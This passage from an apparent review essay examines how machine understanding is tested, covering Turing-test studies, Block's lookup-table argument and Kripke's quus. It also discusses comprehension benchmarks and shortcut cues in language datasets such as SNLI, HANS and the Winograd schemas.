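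In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026; preprint 2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays participants in research. Each participant played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with the witness and an AI system side by side for five minutes, then chose which was human. The researchers included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention. In some games, they gave the language model a persona prompt telling it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They later ran a separate study with fifteen-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

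| AI system | Judged human, 5 minutes | Judged human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | not tested |

Interrogators who guessed at random would pick the model as the human 50% of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona almost three times as often as they picked the real person, so it comfortably passed by the usual rule.

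The drop without the persona is more informative about what the game measures. In those games, the models still had a shorter prompt that told them they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them recent news and details about the study. Even so, GPT-4.5's rate halved and was not significantly better than ELIZA's in either group of participants. What GPT-4.5 had learned in training was the same in both conditions, so a score that doubles when someone adds advice about personality and slang cannot mainly measure how much the model understands.

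Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most common reasons they gave for their verdicts concerned linguistic style, such as a typo. Verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, so a model could fail by knowing too much. Many of the people who mistook ELIZA for the human did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI system.

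Jones and Bergen deny that the models won by superficial tricks alone. They argue that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model that passes has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. They are right that this takes more than slang. ELIZA could not have done it with any persona, because it cannot hold a coherent conversation on any topic that comes up. GPT-4.5 could do that even without the persona, but it usually lost because it lacked an idea of how to pass for a person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen similarly says that the models can appear human but are worse at figuring out what it would take. In the terms of "Does S understand T?", the S that passed was a model together with a human-written description of how to seem human.

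Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result when they followed Turing's rules more closely. They set no time limit, kept AI experts out of the computer games, and ran 37 games with a computer and 37 with a man imitating a woman. Interrogators identified the man in 16 games (43%) and the computer, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 (97%). The model and the prompt probably explain the difference better than the extra time does. GPT-4-Turbo was an older system, and its prompt asked it to write formally, in no more than two sentences, while making frequent grammatical errors, which is an unusual style for a student in a chat. The researchers criticise earlier studies for stopping after five minutes, since their own computer games took about 14 minutes on average. But they found no effect of a game's length on whether the interrogator was right, and the models in the other study also passed at fifteen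 minutes. If the 43% baseline applied to Jones and Bergen's participants, GPT-4.5 with its persona would also have passed by Turing's own rule, because interrogators were right about it in only 27% of games.

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a manuscript by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues dated September 2025, reports a much larger study without live questioning. In 72,191 "Turing-like" tests, 1,916 people and ten AI judges decided whether recorded answers came from a person or a machine. The answers came from six tasks, including writing captions for pictures, naming the first word that comes to mind, and conversation. In conversations, human judges correctly identified people 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time, an average of 56.5%, which is not far above guessing. By Dennett's standard this is weak evidence of thinking, since the judges could not ask anything.

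The study is more useful as evidence about imitation. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a system imitated people and how well it did on conventional measures of performance. Simple machine-learning programs were also much better than people at telling machine answers from human ones. So the answers differed in ways that people missed, and a machine that one judge can't tell from a person may not fool another.

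### A machine that looks up its replies

Block thought it silly to let the nature of intelligence depend on how gullible people are, so he took the judge out of the definition. His improved version defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". He assumed for the sake of argument that "sensibly" could be defined without mentioning intelligence. The word "capacity" includes paralysed people and machines that could respond sensibly but are not disposed to, and it excludes lucky guesses. Block argued that this definition still fails, although it is about as good as an ability-based account of conversation can get.

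Imagine every conversation that two people could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because there are only so many keys and so much time. A large team of programmers goes through the list and keeps each conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To make the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have typed. The machine stores the result. When you type a sentence, it finds the stored conversations that begin with your sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. When you reply, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The argument is then:

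1. If intelligence were the capacity to respond sensibly to any remarks, everything with that capacity would be intelligent.
2. The machine has the capacity, for as long as the test lasts.
3. The machine only matches strings and prints the next one, so it has no intelligence.
4. So intelligence is not that capacity.

Unlike the rule book in the Chinese Room, which could contain almost anything, this machine's procedure is completely specified and trivial. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and typed it in.

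A defender of the ability-based account could object that this merely gives "intelligence" a new meaning. Block answers with a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so they are unknowingly playing each other. You would stop admiring Jones's chess as soon as you found out, and nobody would accuse you of redefining "intelligence". The example is persuasive because it shows that people already care how a performance is produced.

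Another reply, made in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine is unintelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. One obvious difference in behaviour is that the machine has nothing to print once its stored hour is over. Block doubts that such a limit matters, because people have limits too, and nobody could finish a five-hundred-year test.

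### How big the table would have to be

The machine is easy to describe but absurdly large. Take a conversation of 500 words, which is two and a half minutes of talk at normal speed. Each word of English carries about 5 bits of information given the words before it, as if the speaker chose it from 2⁵ = 32 equally likely words. The number of conversations is then

32⁵⁰⁰ = 2²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁷⁵²

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if every atom could store a whole conversation, the table would need more than 10⁶⁷² universes. If the programmers wrote only one reply to each possible remark, only the interrogator's remarks would multiply the number of possible conversations. That would reduce the number to 2¹²⁵⁰, or about 10³⁷⁶, which is still far more than the number of atoms.

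Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, turns the calculation round and works out how long a test the largest possible table could survive. He is generous to the machine. Its store is as big as the universe and holds one bit in every Planck volume, a region about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. That comes to roughly 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word, conversation uses up 16.7 bits a second, so the longest test is

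t = log₂(5 × 10¹⁸³) / 16.7 ≈ 610 / 16.7 ≈ 37 seconds

Making the universe ten times as wide would add only about half a second to the conversation the table could cover, because each extra word multiplies the table's size by 32. The machine also has to fetch its replies in time, and because no signal travels faster than light, the limit drops to 27 seconds. With a more realistic store, a mile in radius and holding a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit is under six seconds.

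Those limits assume people who talk at normal speed, and typed chats are slower. The five-minute conversations in Jones and Bergen's study had a median of eight messages. If the interrogator typed half of them, at ten words each, the table would need 2²⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁶⁰. The universe has enough atoms for that, but the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰, so nobody could build the table. A table of likely remarks would also have no reply to strange messages, such as random letters, and interrogators in the study were most accurate when they typed those.

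The same arithmetic shows that current language models do not work this way. LLaMa-3.1-405B contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, or about 6.5 trillion bits if each takes 16. A table of that size, with one bit for each possible conversation, could only cover conversations of up to eight or nine words, so the model was not looking up stored conversations when it talked for fifteen minutes.

### What survives of the objection

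Block anticipated the complaint about the machine's size and answered that the machine only has to be logically possible. This is the right answer if the target is a definition, because someone who defines intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly is making a claim about every case, including machines that could exist only under different physics. Shieber agrees that a pass does not logically guarantee intelligence, but he defends the test as a source of evidence in this universe.

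For that purpose, Shieber needs to show that a pass reveals a general capacity, and that the machine does not get it from an enormous table. Physics takes care of the table. For the capacity, he compares the test to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If three-quarters of a hundred darts land on red, it is unlikely that less than half of the board is red. Let k be the number of randomly chosen questions, and suppose that the examiner requires more than 75% sensible answers. The chance that a machine which can handle less than half of all questions gets through is below

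e^(−k/16)

This is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions, and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. But the bound depends heavily on the questions being random, and the interrogators who spent their five minutes on small talk drew nearly all of theirs from one small part of the possible range.

In 1978, Dennett had suggested a different repair to Block, which was to define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block points out that this gives up the original idea, since the added condition is about how the machine works inside. That seems right, and it is compatible with Shieber's argument, because people who care how a machine produces its replies can still use those replies, together with some physics, to find out.

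Shieber compares faking a cold with faking fluency in Italian. A boy who coughs and stays in bed might be faking a cold, because a cold has a hidden cause. But a man who converses in perfect Italian for an hour cannot be faking fluency, because talking like that is what fluency is. People who trust the Turing test think intelligence is like fluency. The lookup table shows that intelligence depends at least a little on the hidden cause of the behavior, as a cold does.

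Block also made a more practical argument, which gets less attention. To pass, a machine only has to converse as well as most people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. He suggested that a modest set of stored conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's might be enough. Shieber's calculation rules out a machine that relies on memory alone, but not one that combines some memory with tricks and general rules of limited scope. A suitable persona makes it easier for such a machine to pass. Temtsin and colleagues note that Eugene Goostman closely resembles the casual, misspelling young person in an earlier prompt of Jones and Bergen's, and suspect that the prompt explains the success of the model that was given it.

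### Plus and quus

Even an examiner who could rule out every trick would have to infer a general ability from a finite number of answers. Saul Kripke showed how little those answers determine in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called "quus", here written ⊕:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if both x and y are less than 57  
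x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

You now meet 68 + 57 for the first time and answer 125. A sceptic says you are mistaken, because by "plus" you always meant quus, and the answer is 5. Every sum you had done before fits both rules, so an examiner who had marked all your work could not tell from the marks which rule you were following.

Asking for 68 + 57 rules out this version of quus, but another version agrees with addition up to a thousand, and another up to a million. Any finite list of sums fits infinitely many such rules. Random sampling does not remove the problem, because no method of picking a whole number at random gives every whole number the same chance. This is a problem for Dr Benchmark's fallback position, that understanding falling objects is an ability covering every possible time, because no set of answers could prove that a system has that ability.

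Addition is simpler than quus, which has an extra clause that nothing in your past work called for. People who choose the simplest rule that fits are usually right, but this can go wrong with machines, because a machine's real rule may be more complicated. An eight-digit pocket calculator gives correct sums up to 99,999,999 and displays an error above that, so its behaviour, strictly, fits a relative of quus better than it fits addition.

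People still say that the calculator adds and has run out of digits. They can defend this by opening it up. If the circuit adds the digits from right to left and carries, the error looks like a lack of space, not a different rule. Kripke's sceptic would object that the circuit is also finite, and that calling its limit a lack of space assumes it was built to add. You can ask a calculator's designer what it was built to do. But nobody wrote down the rule that a trained language model follows when it adds, so you can't ask its designers which rule they intended.

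## Definitions of comprehension in terms of what a system can do

In Turing's imitation game, interrogators could ask whatever they liked. Other researchers have decided in advance what a system must do to count as understanding something. Their tests are narrower, which makes it easier to see what a good score means.

### Answering questions about a story

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale University wrote programs that read short stories and answered questions about them. This was difficult largely because stories leave things out. Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* (1975) described understanding as fitting new information into an already organised view of the world, so a program would need a store of everyday knowledge. He proposed supplying some of this knowledge as scripts, which are fixed chains of actions that describe how a familiar situation normally goes, with each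 action making the next one possible. In the four scenes of the restaurant script, the customer enters and sits down, reads the menu and orders, receives the food and eats it, and then asks for the check, tips, pays and leaves.

*What Makes SAM Run?* (Lehnert, 1975) gives a sample session with one of these programs, SAM (Script Applier Mechanism). In the story, a hostess seats John at a restaurant and gives him a menu. The waiter comes over, John orders lobster, the service is quick, and John leaves a large tip and goes. The story doesn't mention eating or paying the bill, but when asked what John ate, SAM prints "Lobster", and when asked who paid the bill, it prints "John".

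SAM gets these answers by matching each sentence to an action in the script. The lobster order belongs to the second scene and the tip to the fourth, so SAM adds the actions in between to its record of the story, including John eating the lobster. It also fills empty roles with default characters, so it reports that the waiter brought the lobster.

SAM answers "why" questions using a ranked set of goals. Eating is at the top. Below it are getting to the restaurant, being seated, ordering, paying and leaving, and below those are small steps such as getting a menu. SAM explains a small step by giving the next goal on the level above. For example, it says the hostess gave John a menu "so John could order". Paying comes after the meal, so SAM explains it by giving the next goal on the same level, and says John paid "so he could leave".

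In *Human and Computational Question Answering* (1977), Lehnert called the ability to answer questions about a text the "strongest possible demonstration of text comprehension". Informally, a program passed if it gave the kind of answers a person would give. The test depended on a model-based account of comprehension, because the answers were supposed to show that the program had built the right chain of causes.

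Searle (1980) designed the Chinese Room with this program in mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the person in the room receives three batches of Chinese writing, which the people outside call a script, a story and questions. Searle was attacking the claim that a machine that answers such questions literally understands the story.

His objection would apply however good SAM's answers were, but there were also questions SAM could not answer. Lehnert describes a story in which a waiter drops John's hamburger on the floor and John eats it. A person would guess that John didn't know it had been dropped. SAM could not, because its script covers only what normally happens. It also could not explain why John would order a hamburger in the first place. SAM's good answers depended on what its programmers knew about restaurants, much as the clever puns of Block's machine depended on its programmers.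 SAM did generalise a little, since the same script works for any dish. But a few right answers about a dinner cannot show whether a system knows what eating is or only has "eat food" listed between "receive food" and "ask for check".

### Predicting, achieving goals, explaining and recreating

Thórisson and Kremelberg, in *Do Machines Understand?* (2017), hold that "understanding" is useful in AI only if it refers to something measurable. They reject two common ways of avoiding the subject. One is to reason that a machine that can do a task must understand it. The other is to assume that machines cannot understand, and conclude that any task a machine can do requires no understanding. They answer the first with the Chinese Room, where a person does the task without understanding it.

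In *Evaluating Understanding* (2017), Bieger and Thórisson list four abilities to test: predicting how a phenomenon will behave, achieving goals with it, explaining it, and creating or recreating it. They work through the tests with an electronic adder, a circuit that takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives their sum as a binary number from 00 (zero) to 11 (three).

- **Prediction** can run forwards or backwards. If the inputs are 1, 1 and 0, the output will be 10. If the output was 11, all three inputs were 1. If it was 01, only one of them was, and a good answer lists all three possibilities.
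- **Goal achievement** requires the system to act. Suppose that the circuit has delays in it, and that the system can set two of the inputs but only watch the third. It has to turn one output to 1 before a deadline while keeping another part of the circuit at 0, so it must work backwards from the deadline to decide when to act.
- **Explanation** might mean saying why the output takes time to change.
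- **Recreation** means producing a model that leaves no aspect of the phenomenon unexplained. The system need not build the thing physically, or nobody could understand the solar system.

Bieger and Thórisson's account is also model-based. They say an agent understands a phenomenon perfectly if its models accurately and completely capture the relations within the phenomenon and between it and other things. Tests only provide evidence of such models. They have no pass mark, and the examiner uses them to gradually map what the system understands.

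Bieger and Thórisson regard testing prediction alone as the least thorough option, and their adder example shows why. Three inputs have only eight combinations, so without the delays, a system could use an eight-row table to predict every output from the inputs and infer the possible inputs from any output. An examiner could detect this by asking about the state of a gate in the middle of the circuit. A system with a good model of the circuit might still lose marks because it can't give more than one answer, so failures also need checking.

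### What a reader should get out of a story

An examiner can fairly easily write questions that cover an adder, because the examiner has a complete diagram of it, but a story has no such diagram. Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* that people who write reading tests for machines choose questions that seem difficult, without first deciding what a reader should comprehend. They compare this to training as a sprinter by doing whatever gym exercises look hard. Systems could often answer simple questions from cues in the wording, but difficult questions tend to leave out whatever people find obvious, which may be just what a machine has missed.

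Dunietz and colleagues propose to start with the content of a passage, meaning the information that it expresses, implies or relies on. For stories, they draw on research into what human readers attend to, and list four kinds of fact:

- spatial: where people and things are throughout the story;
- temporal: what happens, in what order, and how long each state of affairs lasts;
- causal: how events and states lead to other events and states;
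- motivational: how the characters' beliefs, desires and emotions lead them to act.

One example is a story fragment about a dog called Rover. It is raining. Allie arrives, and Rover runs outside, barks when the rain hits him, and goes straight back in. A good reader should know that Rover was in the yard before he went back in, that Allie arrived just before he ran out, and that it is still raining at the end. The reader should also be able to explain why Rover went in by comparing what he did with what he might have done. Going inside kept him from being rained on, as he would have been if he had stayed in the yard, and most dogs prefer not to be rained on.

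To turn this into a test, several people write down all such facts about a story and merge their lists, giving more weight to facts that more of them included. An examiner then asks the system about each fact, preferably in more than one wording. Dunietz and colleagues call the list the least that a machine ought to comprehend, but they don't set a pass mark. They assume that people understand stories by building an internal model that contains these facts, and the questions test for a similar model in the machine.

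A trial multiple-choice test had 201 questions and included at least two wordings of the question about each fact. XLNet, a language model from 2019, answered 37% of the questions correctly, compared with 15% expected from guessing. It answered every wording correctly for only 20% of the facts. Two people averaged 96% on the individual questions and 93% on the facts.

XLNet is long obsolete, but asking for each fact in two wordings is still a good way to find out what a score means. XLNet scored 37% when asked for each fact once, and 20% when it had to get both wordings right. If it had known 37% of the facts, the second score would also have been about 37%. If its answers to the two wordings had been unrelated, the second score would have been about 14% (0.37 × 0.37). The actual score is much closer to 14%, so getting one wording right was only weak evidence that XLNet would get the other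 right.

### Scientific understanding

Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, take an ability-based view. Teachers find out what students understand by setting them questions and exercises, without examining their brains, and Barman and colleagues see no reason to treat machines differently. By their definition, an agent understands a phenomenon scientifically to the degree that it:

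1. has a sufficiently complete representation of the phenomenon;
2. can produce explanations of it that are consistent and fit the evidence;
3. can draw a wide range of correct conclusions about how it would differ if circumstances were different.

They test these with "what", "why" and "what if" questions respectively. For a weight bouncing on a spring, a "what" question might ask for the stiffness of the spring, and a "why" question might ask why a heavier weight bounces more slowly. One of their own "what if" questions is what would happen to the period, the time taken by one full bounce, if the stiffness changed. The formula is

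T = 2π√(m/k)

where T is the period, m the mass of the weight and k the stiffness. Making the spring four times as stiff therefore halves the period. Another of their questions is what would happen if the spring broke. The formula is no help there, so the agent has to know when its explanation stops applying.

Barman and colleagues use "representation" in the first condition to include information that the agent can find in a database or on the internet, although the word sounds model-based. An embedded system with a search engine could therefore meet the condition while storing almost nothing about springs.

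Barman and colleagues keep the easier questions, even though an agent that can answer the "what if" questions can presumably also explain. They want to distinguish an agent that can explain a phenomenon, but not reason about changes to it, from one that can do neither. There are now tests devoted to the third condition. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) introduces one with 220 open questions, 113 of them on science and technology. Each question has its own marking guide instead of a single correct answer.

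Krenn and colleagues proposed a different criterion in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022): a machine has scientific understanding if it can pass that understanding on to a human expert. The machine teaches a student, and a referee questions each of them separately. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, the machine passes. Barman and colleagues point out that a good teacher could fail because of a slow student, and that a teacher and student who were equally wrong would pass. They suggest testing the student before and after the lessons, with different questions on the same material, and testing the teacher separately. This seems clearly better, because it doesn't confuse understanding with skill at teaching.

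### Two verdicts on Rover

Barman and colleagues designed their definition for science, but it also applies easily to Rover's story. For example, two systems could read the story and answer seven questions.

| Question | Type | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is Rover at the end? | what | right | right |
| Did Allie arrive before Rover went out? | what | right | wrong |
| Is it still raining at the end? | what | right | wrong |
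| Why did Rover bark? | why | right | right |
| Why did Rover go back in instead of staying in the yard? | why | right | right |
| What if the door had blown shut behind him? | what if | wrong | right |
| What if Rover had been a duck? | what if | wrong | right |

A did better by the standard of Dunietz and colleagues. The first five questions are about facts on their list, and A got them all right while B missed two. The list includes some reasoning about what might have happened, such as Rover getting wet if he stays outside, but only what is needed to explain the actual events, so it doesn't cover anything about ducks.

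By Barman and colleagues' standard, the result depends on the weight given to each question. If every question counts equally, A and B tie at five out of seven. Barman and colleagues allow different weights but don't specify them. If a "what" question is worth one point, a "why" question two and a "what if" question three, A scores 7 out of 13 (54%) and B scores 11 out of 13 (85%).

Both verdicts are reasonable. Dunietz and colleagues had in mind uses such as reading someone's account of a dispute to see whether they might have a legal case, and a program that muddles the order of events would do that badly. A physicist who wants help planning experiments would probably accept a few wrong facts from a program that gave good answers about what would happen if something changed.

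### How many successes, and over what range?

*Understanding Is a Process* (Blaha, Abrams and colleagues, 2022) reviews a longer history of such definitions. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, defined understanding as a relation between a system, some bodies of knowledge and a set of tasks. By Blaha and colleagues' count, he gave three full definitions and seven varieties of understanding in a single paper, because programs that satisfied one definition fell short of another.

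They conclude that no single test is enough, and that pass-or-fail tests encourage people to think of understanding as a state that a system is either in or not in. They regard it as a process of acquiring, combining and using knowledge, which changes with experience. They propose that examiners ask the system a series of questions in ordinary language and follow up on its failures, as a teacher asks a pupil to explain a wrong answer. The successes and failures together would show how far the system's understanding extends.

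Using many tests is good advice even if understanding is a state rather than a process. Knowing French is a state, and nobody would test it with one question. Blaha and colleagues also hold that only natural language can establish that a machine understands, which seems too strict. A system that keeps meeting its deadlines with the adder, whatever the delays, gives some evidence that it understands the circuit, even if it cannot use natural language.

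None of these definitions specifies how many successes are enough. Barman and colleagues admit that a threshold is hard to set, especially where experts disagree about the criteria, and suggest different thresholds for different contexts. But the range of cases matters at least as much as the number. All 201 questions in the pilot by Dunietz and colleagues were about the same two stories. Another thousand questions about those stories would have shown more precisely how well XLNet handled them, but little about how it would handle a third story. Shieber's argument that a hundred answers can reveal a general capacity depends on drawing the questions at random from the whole range of cases, and nobody has a list of all the stories a reader should be able to understand.

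Researchers have often discovered what range of abilities they had in mind only after a machine passed the test. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) gives chess as an example when discussing a definition of understanding as performance on a particular task. Chess was a stand-in for understanding for nearly 50 years. People still write chess programs, but they no longer claim that winning shows any understanding beyond chess.

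## Right answers reached by shortcuts

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse named Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out answers to people's questions with a hoof. FutureLearn, an online-course provider, puts his accuracy at almost 90%. In 1904 a commission that included two zoologists, a psychologist and a circus manager found no trickery. If answering questions correctly were enough to show understanding, Hans would have counted as understanding arithmetic.

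The commission passed the case to a young psychologist, Oskar Pfungst. Most of his experiments compared a condition "with knowledge", in which the questioner knew the answer, with one "without knowledge" (Skeptical Inquirer, 2013). In one test, the horse's owner whispered a number in Hans's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to add them. Each man knew only his own number, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right, according to Pfungst's account, quoted in Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020). Pfungst concluded that Hans had been watching his questioners, who unknowingly moved slightly when he reached the right number of taps.

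Pfungst found the explanation for Hans's right answers by asking the same questions with the cue removed. Asking more questions in the usual way would only have produced more right answers.

Hans was using a shortcut, a regularity in the test material that yields right answers without the ability the test was meant to require. In tests for machines, the regularity is usually in the wording. People who write thousands of questions fall into habits, and training a model to reduce its errors leads it to use any habit that helps predict the answer. Held-out test questions do not expose this if the same people wrote them, because they contain the same habits.

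### Judging an inference from half of it

Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build a large collection of examples called SNLI, researchers showed paid online workers a photo caption (the premise) and asked them to write three new sentences (the hypotheses): one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. A system reads the premise and one hypothesis and has to say which of the three kinds the hypothesis is.

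In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it lacked the information needed to determine whether a hypothesis followed from its premise. It still got 67% right, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. On MultiNLI, a similar collection with more varied texts, it got about 53%.

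The cues came from the workers' habits. "Nobody" was a sign of a false hypothesis, and so was "sleeping", since sleeping contradicts almost any activity in a photo. Long hypotheses tended to be ones that might be true, because workers added a purpose or a cause. Some habits may have come from the instructions, whose worked example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". Both words became signs of a true hypothesis. Other datasets had similar problems. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* reports that in six of ten entailment datasets, models that saw only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common answer.

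This shows that a system could do fairly well without the premise, but not that the best systems ignored it. To check, Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test questions into those their classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models given the full question scored 93% on the first group and 73% on the second. The cues evidently helped it, but it also used the premise, because a model relying on the cues alone would have failed most of the second group.

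*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) looked for a shortcut that uses both sentences, which is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this rule gives the right answer if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" but the wrong one if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it. About half of those 261 had a negation in the premise, so a model could handle them with a second crude rule based on negation.

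McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs, in which this rule and two narrower versions of it give the wrong answer half the time. They tested four models, including Google's 2018 language model BERT, which scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, all four scored nearly 100% when the rule gave the right answer and mostly below 10% when it gave the wrong one, where guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs like "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

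Adding 30,000 similar examples to the training data fixed most of this, which suggests that the fault was more in the data than in the models. But when the researchers left certain sentence types out of the extra training, BERT sometimes learned a new shortcut. After training on many passive sentences that did not entail the hypothesis, it scored 0% on passive sentences that did.

### An argument without its claim

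*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced a test in which a system reads a claim and a reason, then picks which of two statements connects them. For example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right connecting statement is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. Several simple models did poorly, and the paper concluded that looking at the words alone could not solve the task.

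BERT's best run scored 77%, only three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were suspicious of this result because the task seemed to need knowledge that nobody had given BERT. When they showed BERT only the two connecting statements, without the claim or the reason, its best run still scored 71%.

One cue was the word "not". It appeared in just one of the two statements in 64% of the questions, and picking that statement was right 61% of the time. Someone who did this and guessed on the rest would score

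0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.57

or 57%, so BERT must have combined "not" with other cues.

Niven and Kao then added a copy of every question with the claim reversed. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right connecting statement is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each pair of statements now appears twice, with opposite answers, so a system that uses only the statements gets exactly one of the two right. BERT's average fell to 50%, and its best run reached 53%.

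They concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The 71% alone would not justify this, since a model that uses cues when it has nothing else might still reason when given the whole argument. The balanced test is much better evidence, because any real grasp of the arguments should have raised the score above 50%. But it tested only one model, trained on only 1,210 arguments.

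### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque tried to build this kind of balance into a test from the start. He took the idea from Terry Winograd's 1972 example about a refused permit, which Dennett also used. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed questions about what a pronoun refers to. For example, a system reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and has to say which object is too big. The answer is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", the answer is the suitcase. The examiner picks one version of each pair at random. Levesque and colleagues argued roughly as follows:

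1. The two versions differ only in a special word, and have opposite answers.
2. Any cue in the words they share, such as the order of the nouns, points to the same answer in both, so it is right only half the time.
3. The special word and its replacement appear in similar contexts, so statistics about them won't reveal the answer either.
4. So a system that does better than chance has to work out what is going on.

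The third step is the weakest, and Levesque and colleagues knew that it failed for some pairs. In one example, a racecar zoomed by a school bus because "it" was going fast. The word "fast" already suggests the racecar, so they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They wanted questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that access to a large amount of text wouldn't help much. *A Collection of Winograd Schemas* checked some doubtful cases by comparing how many results Google returned.

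In *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis (2015) hoped that the test would turn researchers away from learning from text and back to the foundations of commonsense reasoning. Machines did badly in the only contest, held in 2016, where the best of six systems scored 58% on a preliminary set of similar pronoun questions. The systems that later did well were language models, which learn from text. By the end of 2019, one with extra training had reached 90% on the original schemas, and in 2020 GPT-3 scored 88% without any extra training.

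Some of the questions did contain cues. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tree that crashes through a roof, after which "I have to get it repaired". People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. Other researchers had found 37 such questions among 273, too few to explain the scores, since someone who got all 37 right and guessed on the others would average only 57%. There were probably subtler cues as well. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes an experiment in which researchers made the sentences nonsensical, so that people would not be expected to answer correctly. The language model RoBERTa still got at least 60%, but it had scored over 80% on the real sentences, so these cues don't fully explain its score either.

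### Filtering out the cues

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, tried to repair the test by collecting far more questions and letting a program find the cues. Online workers wrote pairs of sentences, other workers checked them, and 53,000 questions survived. The filter then worked in four steps:

1. Train RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, discard those, and use it to convert each remaining question into a list of numbers.
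2. Train 64 very simple classifiers on these lists, each on a random 10,000 questions, and have each one answer the questions it did not train on.
3. Remove up to 500 questions that at least 75% of those classifiers got right, since a question that such simple programs can answer probably contains a cue.
4. Repeat until there are fewer than 500 such questions to remove.

This left 12,282 questions. People got 94% and the best model got 79%, but by 2021 another model had reached 91%. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-4 later scored 87.5% with only a few examples in its prompt. It also found that rewording the questions lowered the scores of smaller models.

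As a side effect, the filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. By Kocijan and colleagues' count, 56% of the remaining questions had lost their partner. These questions no longer had Levesque's main protection against tricks, which was that a cue pointing to the right answer for one sentence would point to the wrong answer for its partner. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* reports that models did much worse than people in a follow-up study that used only complete pairs and required both answers to be right.

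Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the creators of the Winograd Schema Challenge, declared the test defeated but did not credit the models with common sense. The creators had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun such as "it" refers to, a machine would have to do the same. In 2011, Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis, one of the creators, that engineers would find clever techniques for handling the test's sentences "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Kocijan and colleagues concede that he was right. They add that the schemas covered little of common sense, and that models which chose the right noun often couldn't pick out the right explanation for the choice.

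Their argument about the test still holds, because a high score can have more than one cause. But their low opinion of the models' common sense is out of date. They based it on systems from 2022 and earlier, which made many elementary mistakes that later systems don't make.

### Questions about missing images

Researchers can repeat the missing-premise experiment on models that accept images by leaving out the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini the questions from six benchmarks of visual understanding without the images, and did not mention that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy.

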